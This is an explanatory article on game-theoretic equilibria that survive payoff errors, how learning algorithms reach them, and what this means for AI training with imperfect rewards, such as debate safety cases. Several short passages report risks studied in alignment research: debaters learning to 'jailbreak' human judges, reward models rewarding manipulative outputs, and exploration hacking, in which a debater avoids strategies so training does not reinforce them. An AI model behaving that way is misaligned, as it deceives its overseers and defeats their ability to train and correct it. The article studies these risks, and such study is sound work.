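# Equilibria that survive payoff errors, their stability under learning, and AI training with imperfect rewards

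## Games, learning agents and approximate rewards

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome of each participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. The theory also applies to a common arrangement in artificial intelligence, in which several systems learn at the same time and each one's reward depends on how the others behave. These rewards usually only approximate what the designers want, so the resulting equilibria may differ from those under the intended rewards. Some equilibria remain the same under the approximate rewards, while others shift or disappear. Learning algorithms also reach some equilibria far more readily than others.

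Debate, a proposal for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly, is one such arrangement. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge decides who is right, and the verdict determines each system's reward. This training is a game because each debater's best policy depends on how the other will reply. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sketched how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe.

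### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A finite game has a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. In joint training, the players are the AI systems, the actions are things they can output or do, and the payoff is the reward. Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. A language model does this when it samples an answer from the probabilities it gives to possible outputs. When players randomise, each player's payoff is the average over the possible combinations of actions, weighted by their probabilities.

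Write $x_i$ for the strategy of player $i$, $x_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s average payoff. A profile $x^*$ names one strategy for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium when, whichever player $i$ and whichever alternative strategy $x_i$ one picks, switching does not pay:

$$u_i(x_i; x^*_{-i}) \le u_i(x^*_i; x^*_{-i}).$$

The condition covers only deviations by one player at a time, so two players can be at an equilibrium even if both would do better by changing strategies together.

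Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, classify equilibria by how players would fare if they deviated. At a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates alone does strictly worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both prisoners confessing is a strict equilibrium, because either would do worse by staying silent alone. At a mixed equilibrium, at least one player randomises. Mixed equilibria are never strict, because a player who randomises between two actions must expect the same payoff from both, or they would drop the worse one, and so they lose nothing by switching to either. Matching Pennies has only a mixed equilibrium. Two players each show one side of a coin, one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, and in equilibrium each shows heads half the time. A few equilibria are neither strict nor mixed, because a player has a second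 action with exactly the same payoff as the first, but almost any small change to the payoffs breaks such a tie.

The margin of a strict equilibrium is the smallest loss any player suffers by switching alone to another action. It measures how wrong a player's comparison of payoffs would have to be before switching looked attractive.

In many training problems, actions vary continuously instead of coming from a short list. A generative adversarial network, for example, trains one network to produce fake images and another to tell them from real ones, and each can adjust its behaviour by arbitrarily small amounts. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies such games, in which each player picks a point from a continuous set and payoffs change smoothly with the choice. Finite games are included, because the set of mixed strategies is continuous.

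### The stag hunt

A small game with both strict and mixed equilibria is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, and any of them may be tempted away by a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave the two-player version these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
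| **You hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

The game is symmetric, so the same table applies to both hunters. Two coding agents would face a similar choice if they could either build a shared tool, which is worth the effort only if both do their half, or each write a quick patch that works whatever the other agent does.

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria, but the one that is worse for both players has the larger margin. If both hunt stag, each earns 4 and would earn 3 by switching alone to hare, so the margin is 1. If both hunt hare, each earns 3 and would earn 0 by switching alone to stag, so the margin is 3.

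In the mixed equilibrium, each hunter is indifferent between stag and hare. If the other hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag earns $4p$ on average and hunting hare earns 3. These are equal when $p = 3/4$, so it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag with probability $3/4$. This equilibrium is poor because each hunter averages 3, no better than hunting hare, and in three-eighths of the hunts one of them hunts stag alone.

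The figure of 3/4 is also the level of trust that stag hunting needs, since a hunter should choose stag only if the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. Skyrms pointed out that a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare will choose hare, which yields a certain 3, over stag, which yields 2 on average. Game theorists therefore call the equilibrium in which both hunt hare risk-dominant.

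### Learning by adding up payoffs

Nothing so far explains how players reach an equilibrium. AI agents in training act, receive rewards and adjust, rather than solving the game in advance. They often do not know the other agents' payoffs or even their own payoff function.

The usual measure of how well such a learner does is regret: the payoff it would have collected from the best single strategy in hindsight, minus what it did collect. Over $T$ rounds, with $x_{i,t}$ for player $i$'s strategy in round $t$,

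$$\text{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{x_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(x_i; x_{-i,t}) - u_i(x_{i,t}; x_{-i,t}) \right].$$

A hunter who goes for stag ten times and finds a partner there six times earns 24 in total. Ten hares would have brought 30, so the hunter's regret is 6, or 0.6 a round. An algorithm is no-regret if this average shrinks to zero (or below) as the rounds go on. The comparison holds the other player's past actions fixed, so it ignores that a partner might have behaved differently towards a more reliable hunter. Low regret is also a weaker property than equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues stress that it constrains average play over time but puts little constraint on what the players do in any given round.

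The best-known family of no-regret algorithms is "follow the regularized leader", or FTRL. Each agent keeps a running score for every action. After each round it adds to each score the payoff that the action earned, or would have earned, and then turns the scores into a strategy for the next round:

$$x_{t+1} = Q(y_{t+1}), \qquad \text{where } y_{t+1} = y_t + \gamma \hat v_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the list of scores, $\hat v_t$ is the list of payoffs as the agent observes them, and $\gamma$ is the learning rate, which sets how much one round counts. The choice rule $Q$ picks the strategy with the highest score after subtracting a penalty $h$, the regularizer:

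$$Q(y) = \arg\max_x \{ \langle y, x \rangle - h(x) \}.$$

The penalty makes the agent shift its weight gradually between actions. Without it, the agent would put all its weight on whichever action was ahead and switch abruptly whenever the lead changed.

Different penalties give different algorithms. If $h(x) = \sum_a x_a \log x_a$, where $a$ runs over the actions, the result is multiplicative weights, also known as exponential weights, and the choice rule becomes a softmax:

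$$x_a = \frac{e^{y_a}}{\sum_b e^{y_b}}.$$

The procedure then reduces to adding up past payoffs and applying a softmax to the totals. In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters start with scores of zero, so that each hunts stag half the time, and set $\gamma = 1$. Stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so the new scores are 2 and 3, and the softmax gives stag a probability of 27%. Because the other hunter now hunts stag less often, stag earns only 1.08. The scores become 3.08 and 6, and the probability falls to 5%. If both hunters start at 80%, the probability rises instead, to 83%, 87% and then 92%. When both start with the same probability of hunting stag, that probability rises if it starts above the mixed equilibrium of 75% and falls if it starts below.

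FTRL is an idealisation of how AI systems learn, since a language model adjusts billions of weights and keeps no separate score for each possible output. But the FTRL family includes forms of gradient ascent, which repeatedly shift a strategy slightly in the direction that raises its payoff, and these are closer to how AI systems are usually trained.

### Intended rewards, training rewards and three kinds of error

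The payoffs here are those the agents receive. The payoffs that designers want agents to pursue are the intended reward, which defines the intended game. The payoffs that training uses are the training reward, which defines the training game. The difference between the two rewards is a payoff perturbation.

Designers rarely have the intended reward in a form that a computer can apply millions of times. A common substitute is a reward model, a second AI system that learns from human ratings how to score outputs. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of open problems, attributes the faults of reward models to the limits of human raters and to the models' errors in generalizing from the raters' judgments to new cases. A reward model trained on flawed ratings can learn to routinely give high scores to subtly incorrect or manipulative outputs.

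How much such faults matter depends on the kind of error they produce. Giannou and colleagues write an agent's feedback as the true payoff plus an error, and split the error into noise, which averages to zero, and a part that does not average to zero. If a grader scores each hare as 2 or 4 with equal probability, every score is off by one point, but the average of 3 is correct. Noise arises even with a perfect grader, because the other players randomise. A stag hunter whose partner turns up three times in four receives 4 or 0 on each hunt, never the average of 3.

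Suppose the grader scores every hare as 3.5. More data will not remove this fixed systematic error. The agents are in effect playing a different stag hunt, in which a hare is worth half a point more. Because FTRL adds up payoffs, the fixed error increasingly outweighs random noise as training goes on. After 100 rounds, the coin-tossing grader has typically thrown the running total for hare off by about 10 points, and the grader with the fixed error has thrown it off by 50. After 10,000 rounds, the figures are about 100 and 5,000. The convergence results of Giannou and colleagues therefore require any systematic error to fade over time. A permanent error breaks that condition if we treat the intended game as the true one. The results still apply if we treat the training game as the true one, since the feedback is accurate about that game, but then they describe where agents end up in a game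 the designers did not mean to set.

The error can also depend on how the agents behave. Suppose a grader overscores hare hunting by an amount that grows with how common it is, from 0 points when nobody hunts hare to 2 points when everybody does, perhaps because practised hare hunters learn to make a hare look impressive. No single payoff table describes this grader, and an auditor who checked it while both agents were hunting stag would find almost nothing wrong. Debate is a more realistic example. The UK AISI alignment team warns in its 2025 research agenda that human judges may be systematically wrong on particular topics, or that there may be reliable ways to "jailbreak" them. As debaters get better at winning, they could learn to exploit those weaknesses.

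A reward model that nobody updates falls between these cases. It gives each output a fixed score, so it defines one training game. But its designers will have measured its accuracy on the outputs that agents produced before training, and training moves the agents towards outputs that the model overrates. A small measured error is therefore weak evidence that the error will be small on the outputs agents produce after training.

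### Why alignment researchers ask about training equilibria

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Some of this work now relies explicitly on claims about equilibria. UK AISI's agenda aims to train honest systems by combining "theory about training equilibria" with experiments on what training produces. Equilibrium arguments are attractive because they could cover systems whose individual answers no human can check. If honesty is the best strategy for both sides in a debate between AI systems, then systems that have learned to debate well will be honest, however capable they are.

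Buhl and colleagues set out four claims that a developer must defend to make such an argument: that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game; that in any such equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases; that the error rate stays low during deployment; and that the setting can tolerate that many errors. "Global" means that each debater is close to its best possible strategy, not just unable to improve through small changes. The argument also assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

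Much of the doubt concerns the first claim. UK AISI notes in its agenda that its guarantees are about the equilibria of games, and that we need a further reason to believe that training has reached an equilibrium when it settles down. For instance, a debater might avoid trying a high-reward strategy so that training does not reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists as an open problem whether one can derive a learning rate for debate training that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026, says that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them.

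The assumption about human judgments raises a separate problem. Even if training reaches an equilibrium, it will be an equilibrium of the training game, which may not be an equilibrium of the game the designers intended. An equilibrium of both games would solve this problem. Lotidis and colleagues call an equilibrium strategically robust if it remains an equilibrium in every sufficiently close game, and they prove that FTRL converges to such an equilibrium with high probability when it starts nearby. They do not offer their theorems as a method for aligning AI systems, but the results suggest that designers could write a reward close to the intended one, find a robust equilibrium of the resulting game, and train the agents towards it.

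Whether an equilibrium that survives reward errors can serve as a training target in this way depends on how close the two rewards must be, whether real errors stay that small once agents optimise against them, and whether learning starts near the right equilibrium. It also depends on which equilibria survive. In the stag hunt, both strict equilibria survive small errors, but the one in which everybody hunts hare tolerates larger errors.

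## Survival of an equilibrium in games with finitely many actions

An equilibrium can survive a small change in payoffs in three senses. First, the same strategies may still form an exact equilibrium. Only strict equilibria survive every small error in this sense. Second, the strategies may stop being an equilibrium, but a new equilibrium may exist close by. In almost every finite game, this kind of nearby equilibrium exists for each original equilibrium after a small error. Third, the same strategies may remain an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a stated small amount by deviating. This is true for every equilibrium of every game.

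Player $i$'s payoff is $u_i$ in the intended game and $\hat u_i$ in the training game. Payoff errors are at most $\delta$ if $|\hat u_i(a) - u_i(a)| \le \delta$ for every player $i$ and every combination of actions $a$. Each player's average payoff then also differs by at most $\delta$ between the two games when players randomise.

### The same strategies remain an equilibrium

Lotidis and colleagues call an equilibrium strategically robust if it survives in the exact sense. For games with continuous actions they have to compare the slopes of the payoff functions, but they note that comparing the payoffs themselves is enough in finite games.

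Take a strict equilibrium $a^*$ of the intended game with margin $m$, so that any player who switches alone to another action loses at least $m$. An error of at most $\delta$ can lower the equilibrium payoff by $\delta$ and raise the payoff from switching by $\delta$. In the training game, therefore,

$$\hat u_i(a^*) - \hat u_i(a_i; a^*_{-i}) \ge [u_i(a^*) - \delta] - [u_i(a_i; a^*_{-i}) + \delta] \ge m - 2\delta.$$

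If $\delta$ is below $m/2$, the right-hand side is positive, so switching still lowers a player's payoff. Randomising over other actions lowers it too, since the resulting payoff is an average of these lower payoffs. A strict equilibrium therefore remains a strict equilibrium under every payoff error below half its margin.

In the stag hunt the margins are 1 and 3, so the equilibrium where both hunt stag survives every error below 0.5, and the one where both hunt hare survives every error below 1.5. Neither limit can be raised. For example, if training scores a shared stag as 3.5 instead of 4, and a hare caught while the other hunts stag as 3.5 instead of 3, the hunters are indifferent between stag and hare. Any further error in the same directions makes hare the better choice.

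That is the worst case, because the grader underscores stags and overscores hares at the same time. If it scores stags correctly, it must overscore hares by a full point before hunting stag together stops being an equilibrium. Payoffs for outcomes that require more than one player to deviate do not matter. For example, how training scores two hunters who both catch hares does not affect whether hunting stag together is an equilibrium.

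The same argument works with the two games exchanged. If a strict equilibrium of the training game has margin $\hat m$ and all payoff errors are smaller than $\hat m/2$, it is also a strict equilibrium of the intended game. This version is more useful to a designer, who can examine the training game but not the intended one. The hard part is justifying the belief that the errors are small enough.

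An equilibrium can survive a payoff error and still become harder for agents to reach. If a grader scores every hare as 3.5, both hunting stag remains a strict equilibrium, but stag is now the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it more than 87.5% of the time, up from 75%. Two agents that both start by hunting stag 80% of the time therefore learn to hunt hare, whereas under the intended payoffs they would learn to hunt stag.

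In a finite game, the strict equilibria are the only ones that survive all sufficiently small payoff errors exactly. At a mixed equilibrium, some player randomises between actions that earn the same. If an error raises that player's payoff from one of these actions even slightly, whatever the other players do, that action becomes strictly better than the rest and the player should stop randomising. A pure equilibrium that isn't strict fails in the same way, because a small bonus for an equally good alternative makes that alternative strictly better.

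### A nearby profile is an equilibrium

What happens to a mixed equilibrium instead is easiest to see in matching pennies. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the column player's payoffs are the reverse. Now raise the row player's payoff for two heads from 1 to 1.2 and leave everything else alone. The row player's payoffs become:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
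|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1.2 | −1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1 | 1 |

If the column player shows heads with probability $q$, the row player earns $1.2q - (1-q)$ on average from heads and $(1-q) - q$ from tails. These are equal when $4.2q = 2$, so the error in the row player's payoff lowers the column player's equilibrium $q$ from 0.5 to about 0.476. The row player still shows heads half the time, because that probability has to keep the column player indifferent and the column player's payoffs have not changed.

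This equilibrium is essential, meaning that for any neighbourhood of it, however small, every game with sufficiently close payoffs has an equilibrium in that neighbourhood. Wu and Jiang introduced the notion in 1962, and *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (2000) develops it further. Lotidis and colleagues point out that their own requirement is considerably stronger, since the nearby game must keep exactly the same equilibrium.

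Harsanyi gives a test for essentiality in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*. He writes the conditions for an equilibrium as a system of equations in the players' probabilities, and calls an equilibrium regular if the system's Jacobian, the determinant of its partial derivatives, is not zero there. The solution then moves smoothly when the payoffs change. Matching pennies shows the idea with a single equation. If the column player plays heads with probability $q$, the row player originally gets $4q - 2$ more from heads than from tails. This difference is zero at $q = 0.5$ and has slope 4. Adding 0.2 to the row player's payoff for two heads raises the difference by $0.2q$, or about 0.1. To return the difference to zero, $q$ has to fall by about $0.1/4 = 0.025$, close to the exact shift of 0.024.

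The same error moves the equilibrium further when the slope is shallower. If the players win or lose only 0.1 per round, the slope is 0.4, and adding 0.2 to the payoff for two heads moves $q$ from 0.5 to one third. Essentiality guarantees only that the shift goes to zero as the error does, and doesn't limit the shift for an error of a given size.

Harsanyi proved, however, that in almost all finite games every equilibrium is regular. "Almost all" means that the exceptions form a closed set of measure zero, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would produce one with probability zero. Van Damme (1981), in *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form*, later proved that all regular equilibria are essential. Harsanyi also proved that almost all finite games have a finite, odd number of equilibria. For example, the stag hunt has three and matching pennies has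 one.

When a team of agents all receive the same reward, they are playing a game with identical payoffs. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) shows that almost all such games also have a finite, odd number of equilibria, all of them regular. This does not follow from the theorems above, which hold for almost all games, because games with identical payoffs are a measure-zero subset of all games and could all have been exceptions.

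Designers often write reward rules that give many outcomes exactly the same payoff, which would almost never happen if rewards were drawn at random. Suppose two agents each choose to work or idle, and both receive 1 if both work and 0 otherwise. Both idling is an equilibrium, because an agent that works alone still gets 0. This equilibrium is not essential, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the payoffs can leave no equilibrium near it. With any positive bonus for working, even 0.01 or less, each agent does better by working whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to work.

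Game theorists have other tests that discard such equilibria, but most of them perturb something other than payoffs. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, supposes that players occasionally choose the wrong action. *Fixed Points of Parameterized Perturbations* describes it as requiring that at least some small perturbations of this kind leave an equilibrium nearby. The equilibrium in which both agents idle fails this test, since an agent whose partner works by mistake once in a hundred rounds earns 0.01 on average by working and nothing by idling. *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986) defines stability for sets of equilibria instead of single ones, and requires an equilibrium near the set after every sufficiently small perturbation. It offers several versions of this definition, and *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*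 (Hillas, 1990) explains that they differ in what counts as a small perturbation. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) conjectures that robustness to mistakes and robustness to payoff errors differ in finite games generally. For a designer worried about inaccurate rewards, passing Selten's test is therefore only indirect evidence that an equilibrium will survive. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies passes the test but does not remain an exact equilibrium under payoff errors, and learning algorithms tend not to settle at such equilibria.

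Essentiality guarantees that an equilibrium of the intended game has one near it in the training game. But the training game may also have equilibria far from every intended one, and agents may learn those. In *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, Balcan and Braverman (2010) study the condition a designer would want: every equilibrium of every game within a given payoff error lies within a given distance of some equilibrium of the original. Some games satisfy this condition for useful values of the error and distance, and others do not. The working game above fails this condition badly if the intended reward includes a small bonus for working and none for idling, and the training reward omits the bonus.

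### The same strategies remain an approximate equilibrium

The weakest form of survival needs no assumption about the game. Suppose $x^*$ is an equilibrium of the training game and payoffs err by at most $\delta$. For any player $i$ and any alternative strategy $x_i$,

$$u_i(x_i; x^*_{-i}) \le \hat u_i(x_i; x^*_{-i}) + \delta \le \hat u_i(x^*) + \delta \le u_i(x^*) + 2\delta.$$

The outer steps replace one game's payoff with the other's, which changes it by at most $\delta$ each time. The middle step holds because $x^*$ is an equilibrium of the training game. So no agent can gain more than $2\delta$ by deviating in the intended game, which makes $x^*$ a $2\delta$-approximate equilibrium of that game. If training stops where agents can still gain up to $\eta$ by deviating in the training game, the bound becomes $\eta + 2\delta$.

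For two-player games, Balcan and Braverman prove the slightly stronger result that every action a player uses with positive probability, however small, has a payoff within $2\delta$ of that player's best available payoff. They also show that equilibria of games within error $\delta$ always lie close to equilibria of the original game exactly when all approximate equilibria of this stronger kind, with slack $2\delta$, lie close to exact ones.

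In matching pennies the bound is loose. The error was 0.2, so neither player should be able to gain more than 0.4. Against a column player who shows heads 47.6% of the time, the row player can gain only about 0.048 under the original payoffs, by always showing tails.

A small incentive to deviate can still go with a very bad outcome. Let the intended reward in the working game pay 1 to each agent if both work, plus 0.01 to any agent that works. Both working is then the only equilibrium of the intended game. If the training reward omits the 0.01, payoffs err by 0.01 and both idling becomes an equilibrium of the training game. In the intended game, an idle agent could gain just 0.01 by working alone, which is within the bound. Yet both agents receive nothing where they could have had 1.01 each. (A small charge for effort in the training reward would even make idling strict.)

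A developer who relies on the $2\delta$ bound therefore has to show that every approximate equilibrium of the intended game is acceptable, not only the exact ones. The debate safety case of Buhl and colleagues takes this form because it requires a low error rate in any approximate equilibrium. Reward error uses up part of the approximation error that such a claim allows.

### Errors that add up over many steps

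AI agents often act many times before an episode ends, and each step can bring an inaccurate reward. An agent then chooses a policy, a rule for acting in each situation, and its payoff is its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. Write $\beta$ for the discount factor, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\beta^t$ times as much as one now. If each reward errs by at most $\delta$, the return errs by at most

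$$\delta + \beta\delta + \beta^2\delta + \cdots = \frac{\delta}{1-\beta}.$$

Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/(1-\beta)$ in the previous argument shows that an equilibrium of the training game is a $2\delta/(1-\beta)$-approximate equilibrium of the intended game. With a discount factor of $\beta = 0.99$, the bound is $200\delta$, so if the reward errs by up to 0.01 per step, each agent can gain at most 2 points of return by deviating.

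If rewards range from 0 to 1, returns range from 0 to 100, so 2 points is 2% of the range, the same proportion as in a game with one step. But 2 points is large compared with the effect of many decisions, which change only a few steps. An agent that ignores an instruction once and loses 1 point is still well within the bound. The half-margin rule becomes stricter in the same way. If every change of policy at an equilibrium loses at least 1 point of return, the error per step has to stay below 0.005 to protect that equilibrium.

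Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, derive a bound of this kind for rewards learned from comparisons. Each agent in a cooperating team has its own evaluator, who compares pairs of short stretches of behaviour and prefers one. A separate reward model for each agent learns from those preferences, and the team trains on the sum of the models' scores. If every model errs by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, an equilibrium under the learned reward is an approximate equilibrium under the true one, with slack

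$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{1-\beta}$$

for $n$ agents. The factor $n$ appears because the errors of $n$ models can add up in the shared reward, so this is the general bound with $\delta = n\varepsilon$. One of their test tasks has three agents that must cover three landmarks without colliding, and they train with a discount factor of 0.99. An error of 0.01 in each model then gives a bound of 6 points, against 2 for a single reward with the same error.

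The weak point of this bound is its assumption that one $\varepsilon$ covers every state and every combination of actions. Mu and colleagues also prove how the error shrinks with more data, but for finite data that result limits only the average error over the kinds of behaviour that the evaluators compared. Even when this average is low, errors can be large on behaviour the evaluators rarely saw, and an agent that deviates may well produce such behaviour. In their experiments, agents trained on the learned rewards earned about as much as agents trained on the true ones, with a slightly lower final return on the landmark task. This is encouraging about performance, but Mu and colleagues did not measure how much any single agent could have gained by deviating, which is what the bound concerns.

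### Payoff changes that leave every equilibrium in place

All of these bounds count an error as harmful in proportion to its size, but some very large errors do no harm. If each hunter gets an extra 10 points whenever the other one hunts stag, the payoffs against a stag hunter become 14 for stag and 13 for hare, and the margin is still 1. The bonus doesn't depend on a hunter's own choice, so it gives no reason to choose differently. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number is also harmless, because it doesn't change which strategy is best against any behaviour of the others, including random behaviour.

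Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved that this list is complete for rules that replace each payoff with a function of that payoff, possibly a different function for each combination of actions. If such a rule keeps the set of equilibria unchanged in every game, it must multiply each player's payoffs by a positive constant and add terms that depend only on the other players' actions. Other rules of this type may still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged, just as small errors preserve strict equilibria.

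A designer should therefore measure errors in the payoff differences between a player's own actions. Taking differences cancels any part of the error that depends only on the other players' actions, so the 10-point bonus counts as an error of size zero, rather than 10 as under the earlier definition.

Rescaling has to apply to a player's whole reward to be sure of preserving the equilibria. In Mu and colleagues' setting, evaluators' comparisons determine each agent's reward only up to scale and a constant, and the bound assumes that all the models share one scale. If the scales differed, the sum would weight one agent's contribution more heavily than another's, and the equilibria could change. Even a uniform rescaling affects learning, because doubling every payoff has the same effect on an FTRL agent as doubling its learning rate.

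Payoff terms that depend only on the other players' actions do not change a player's incentives in a single hunt, but they can reverse which equilibrium is better for the players. If each hunter gets 5 extra points when the other hunts hare, two hare hunters get 8 each, while two stag hunters still get 4. These terms can change incentives when a player can influence the others' actions. If the same two hunters meet every day, a bonus for having a partner who hunts stag gives each hunter a reason to hunt stag today so that the partner will do so tomorrow.

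A change in payoffs can move a mixed equilibrium even if it preserves each player's ranking of the outcomes. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for a shared stag from 4 to 10 preserves both hunters' rankings and both strict equilibria. But the probability of hunting stag in the mixed equilibrium falls from 0.75 to 0.3, the solution of $10p = 3$. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, state that rewards which rank all courses of events in the same order have the same Nash equilibria. Their proof treats the other agents' behaviour as part of a deterministic environment, so it does not extend to agents that randomise, and the stag hunt shows that the claim fails for them.

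Games with many steps allow one more kind of harmless change. Designers often add extra rewards for progress when the real reward comes rarely, a practice known as reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number $\phi(s)$, the potential, to each state $s$ of the environment, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra $\beta\phi(s') - \phi(s)$. Over $T$ steps nearly everything cancels:

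$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta^t \left[ \beta\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \right] = \beta^T \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0).$$

If the process never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which no policy can change. Abboud and Gal trace the method to 1999 work by Ng and colleagues on single agents, which Devlin and Kudenko extended to Nash equilibria in 2011.

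When episodes end, the first term does not vanish, so the final state matters. If the discount factor is 0.99, an episode lasts 20 steps, and the potential is 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, an agent earns about 8.2 extra points for being at the goal when the episode ends. It would give up any smaller amount of real reward to finish there. Setting the potential to zero in all final states removes the problem.

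A designer cannot assume that an accidental reward error comes from a potential, because nothing makes a reward model's mistakes cancel along every path. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) shows that any shaping reward that does not come from a potential may change the equilibria of some game.

Even a correct potential preserves only the set of equilibria, so agents may learn a different equilibrium with shaping than without it. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that shaping with a fixed potential may lead agents to converge to less desirable equilibria.

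## Survival of an equilibrium in games with continuous actions

In a finite game, a strict equilibrium survives every payoff error below half its margin. This rule fails when players choose from a continuous range, because a small enough deviation may barely lower the player's payoff, and a tiny payoff error can then make it profitable. Lotidis and colleagues prove that, for every equilibrium of every continuous game, an arbitrarily small payoff error can stop the players' actions from being an equilibrium.

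The proof depends on slopes. Write $v_i(x)$ for the gradient of player $i$'s payoff with respect to that player's own action:

$$v_i(x) = \nabla_{x_i} u_i(x_i; x_{-i}).$$

The vector $v_i(x)$ lists the slope of the player's payoff in each coordinate of its action, so it is a single slope when the action is a single number. If the player moves in direction $z_i$, its payoff initially changes at the rate $\langle v_i(x), z_i \rangle$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. At an equilibrium this rate cannot be positive in any direction the player can move. An error that hardly changes payoffs can therefore destroy the equilibrium by reversing a slope in a very small region around it.

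### Tiny payoff errors that destroy an equilibrium

Take a game with one player, who picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and receives $u(x) = x$. The best choice is $x = 1$, and the payoff falls steadily as the player moves away from it. Lotidis and colleagues' construction subtracts a steep exponential term:

$$\hat u(x) = x - \varepsilon e^{2(x-1)/\varepsilon}.$$

The exponent is zero at $x = 1$ and negative everywhere else, so the error equals $\varepsilon$ at $x = 1$ and is smaller elsewhere. The slope, however, becomes $1 - 2e^{2(x-1)/\varepsilon}$, which is $-1$ at $x = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the curve looks like this:

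| $x$ | Original payoff | Payoff with error | Slope with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9500 | 0.9500 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.9800 | 0.9798 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.9900 | 0.9886 | 0.73 |
| 0.9965 | 0.9965 | 0.9915 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.9900 | −1.00 |

The new curve follows the old one almost exactly until $x$ is close to 1, then turns downward. It peaks at $x \approx 0.9965$, so $x = 1$ is no longer an equilibrium. It is still an approximate one, since the player gains only 0.0015 by moving to the peak.

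For a general game, the construction changes one player's payoff to

$$\hat u_i(x) = u_i(x) - \varepsilon \exp\left( \tfrac{2}{\varepsilon} \langle v_i(x^*), x_i - x_i^* \rangle \right).$$

Because $x^*$ is an equilibrium, the inner product is never positive, and the error stays between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Differentiating shows that the player's gradient at $x^*$ changes from $v_i(x^*)$ to $-v_i(x^*)$. The payoff now rises in any direction in which it used to fall at a positive rate. The construction works whenever at least one player has such a direction.

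At the remaining equilibria, every player's payoff has zero slope in every direction. Adding a small linear term to one player's payoff is enough to stop such a point from being an equilibrium. For example, the payoff $-(x - 0.5)^2$ peaks at 0.5, and adding $\varepsilon(x - 0.5)$ moves the peak to $0.5 + \varepsilon/2$. Lotidis and colleagues add a similar term to one player's payoff in the general case. Both constructions preserve concavity, the property that a player's payoff curve never bends upwards, so restricting attention to concave games does not prevent the problem.

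The exponential construction doesn't work in finite games because payoffs are linear in each player's own probabilities. In the stag hunt, a hunter's payoff is linear in their own probability of hunting stag, and so is any error in that payoff. If the error is at most $\delta$ at probabilities 0 and 1, its slope is at most $2\delta$. Small payoff errors therefore change the slopes only slightly.

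### Measuring errors by slopes

Lotidis and colleagues therefore compare continuous games by their gradients. If $v(x)$ collects the gradients of all players in the original game and $\hat v(x)$ those in the changed game, the distance between the games is

$$\text{dist}(\mathcal G, \hat{\mathcal G}) = \sup_x \| v(x) - \hat v(x) \|_*.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ of a payoff gradient is the largest rate at which the payoff can change per unit of change in the action. In a game with one player and a one-dimensional action, the distance between two games is the largest slope error at any point.

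By this measure the exponential error is large. Its slope reaches 2 at $x = 1$ however small $\varepsilon$ is, so the distance between the two games is always 2. The linear tilt has slope $\varepsilon$ everywhere, so it remains a small change.

In a continuous game, an equilibrium $x^*$ is strategically robust if there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that $x^*$ is also an equilibrium of every game within $\varepsilon$ of the original under this distance.

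Like payoff differences in finite games, slopes are unaffected by terms that depend only on the other players' actions. If slopes err by at most $\varepsilon$, the payoff difference between two of a player's own actions errs by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between them. The exponential example shows that small errors in payoff differences do not guarantee small errors in slopes.

### The geometry of robust equilibria

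A marble sits on a rectangular tray with raised edges. If it is in a corner and the tray tilts diagonally into that corner, a slight change of tilt leaves it there. If it rests against the middle of one side and the tray tilts straight toward that side, a slight change makes it roll along the side. If it rests in the middle of a level tray, the slightest tilt makes it roll away.

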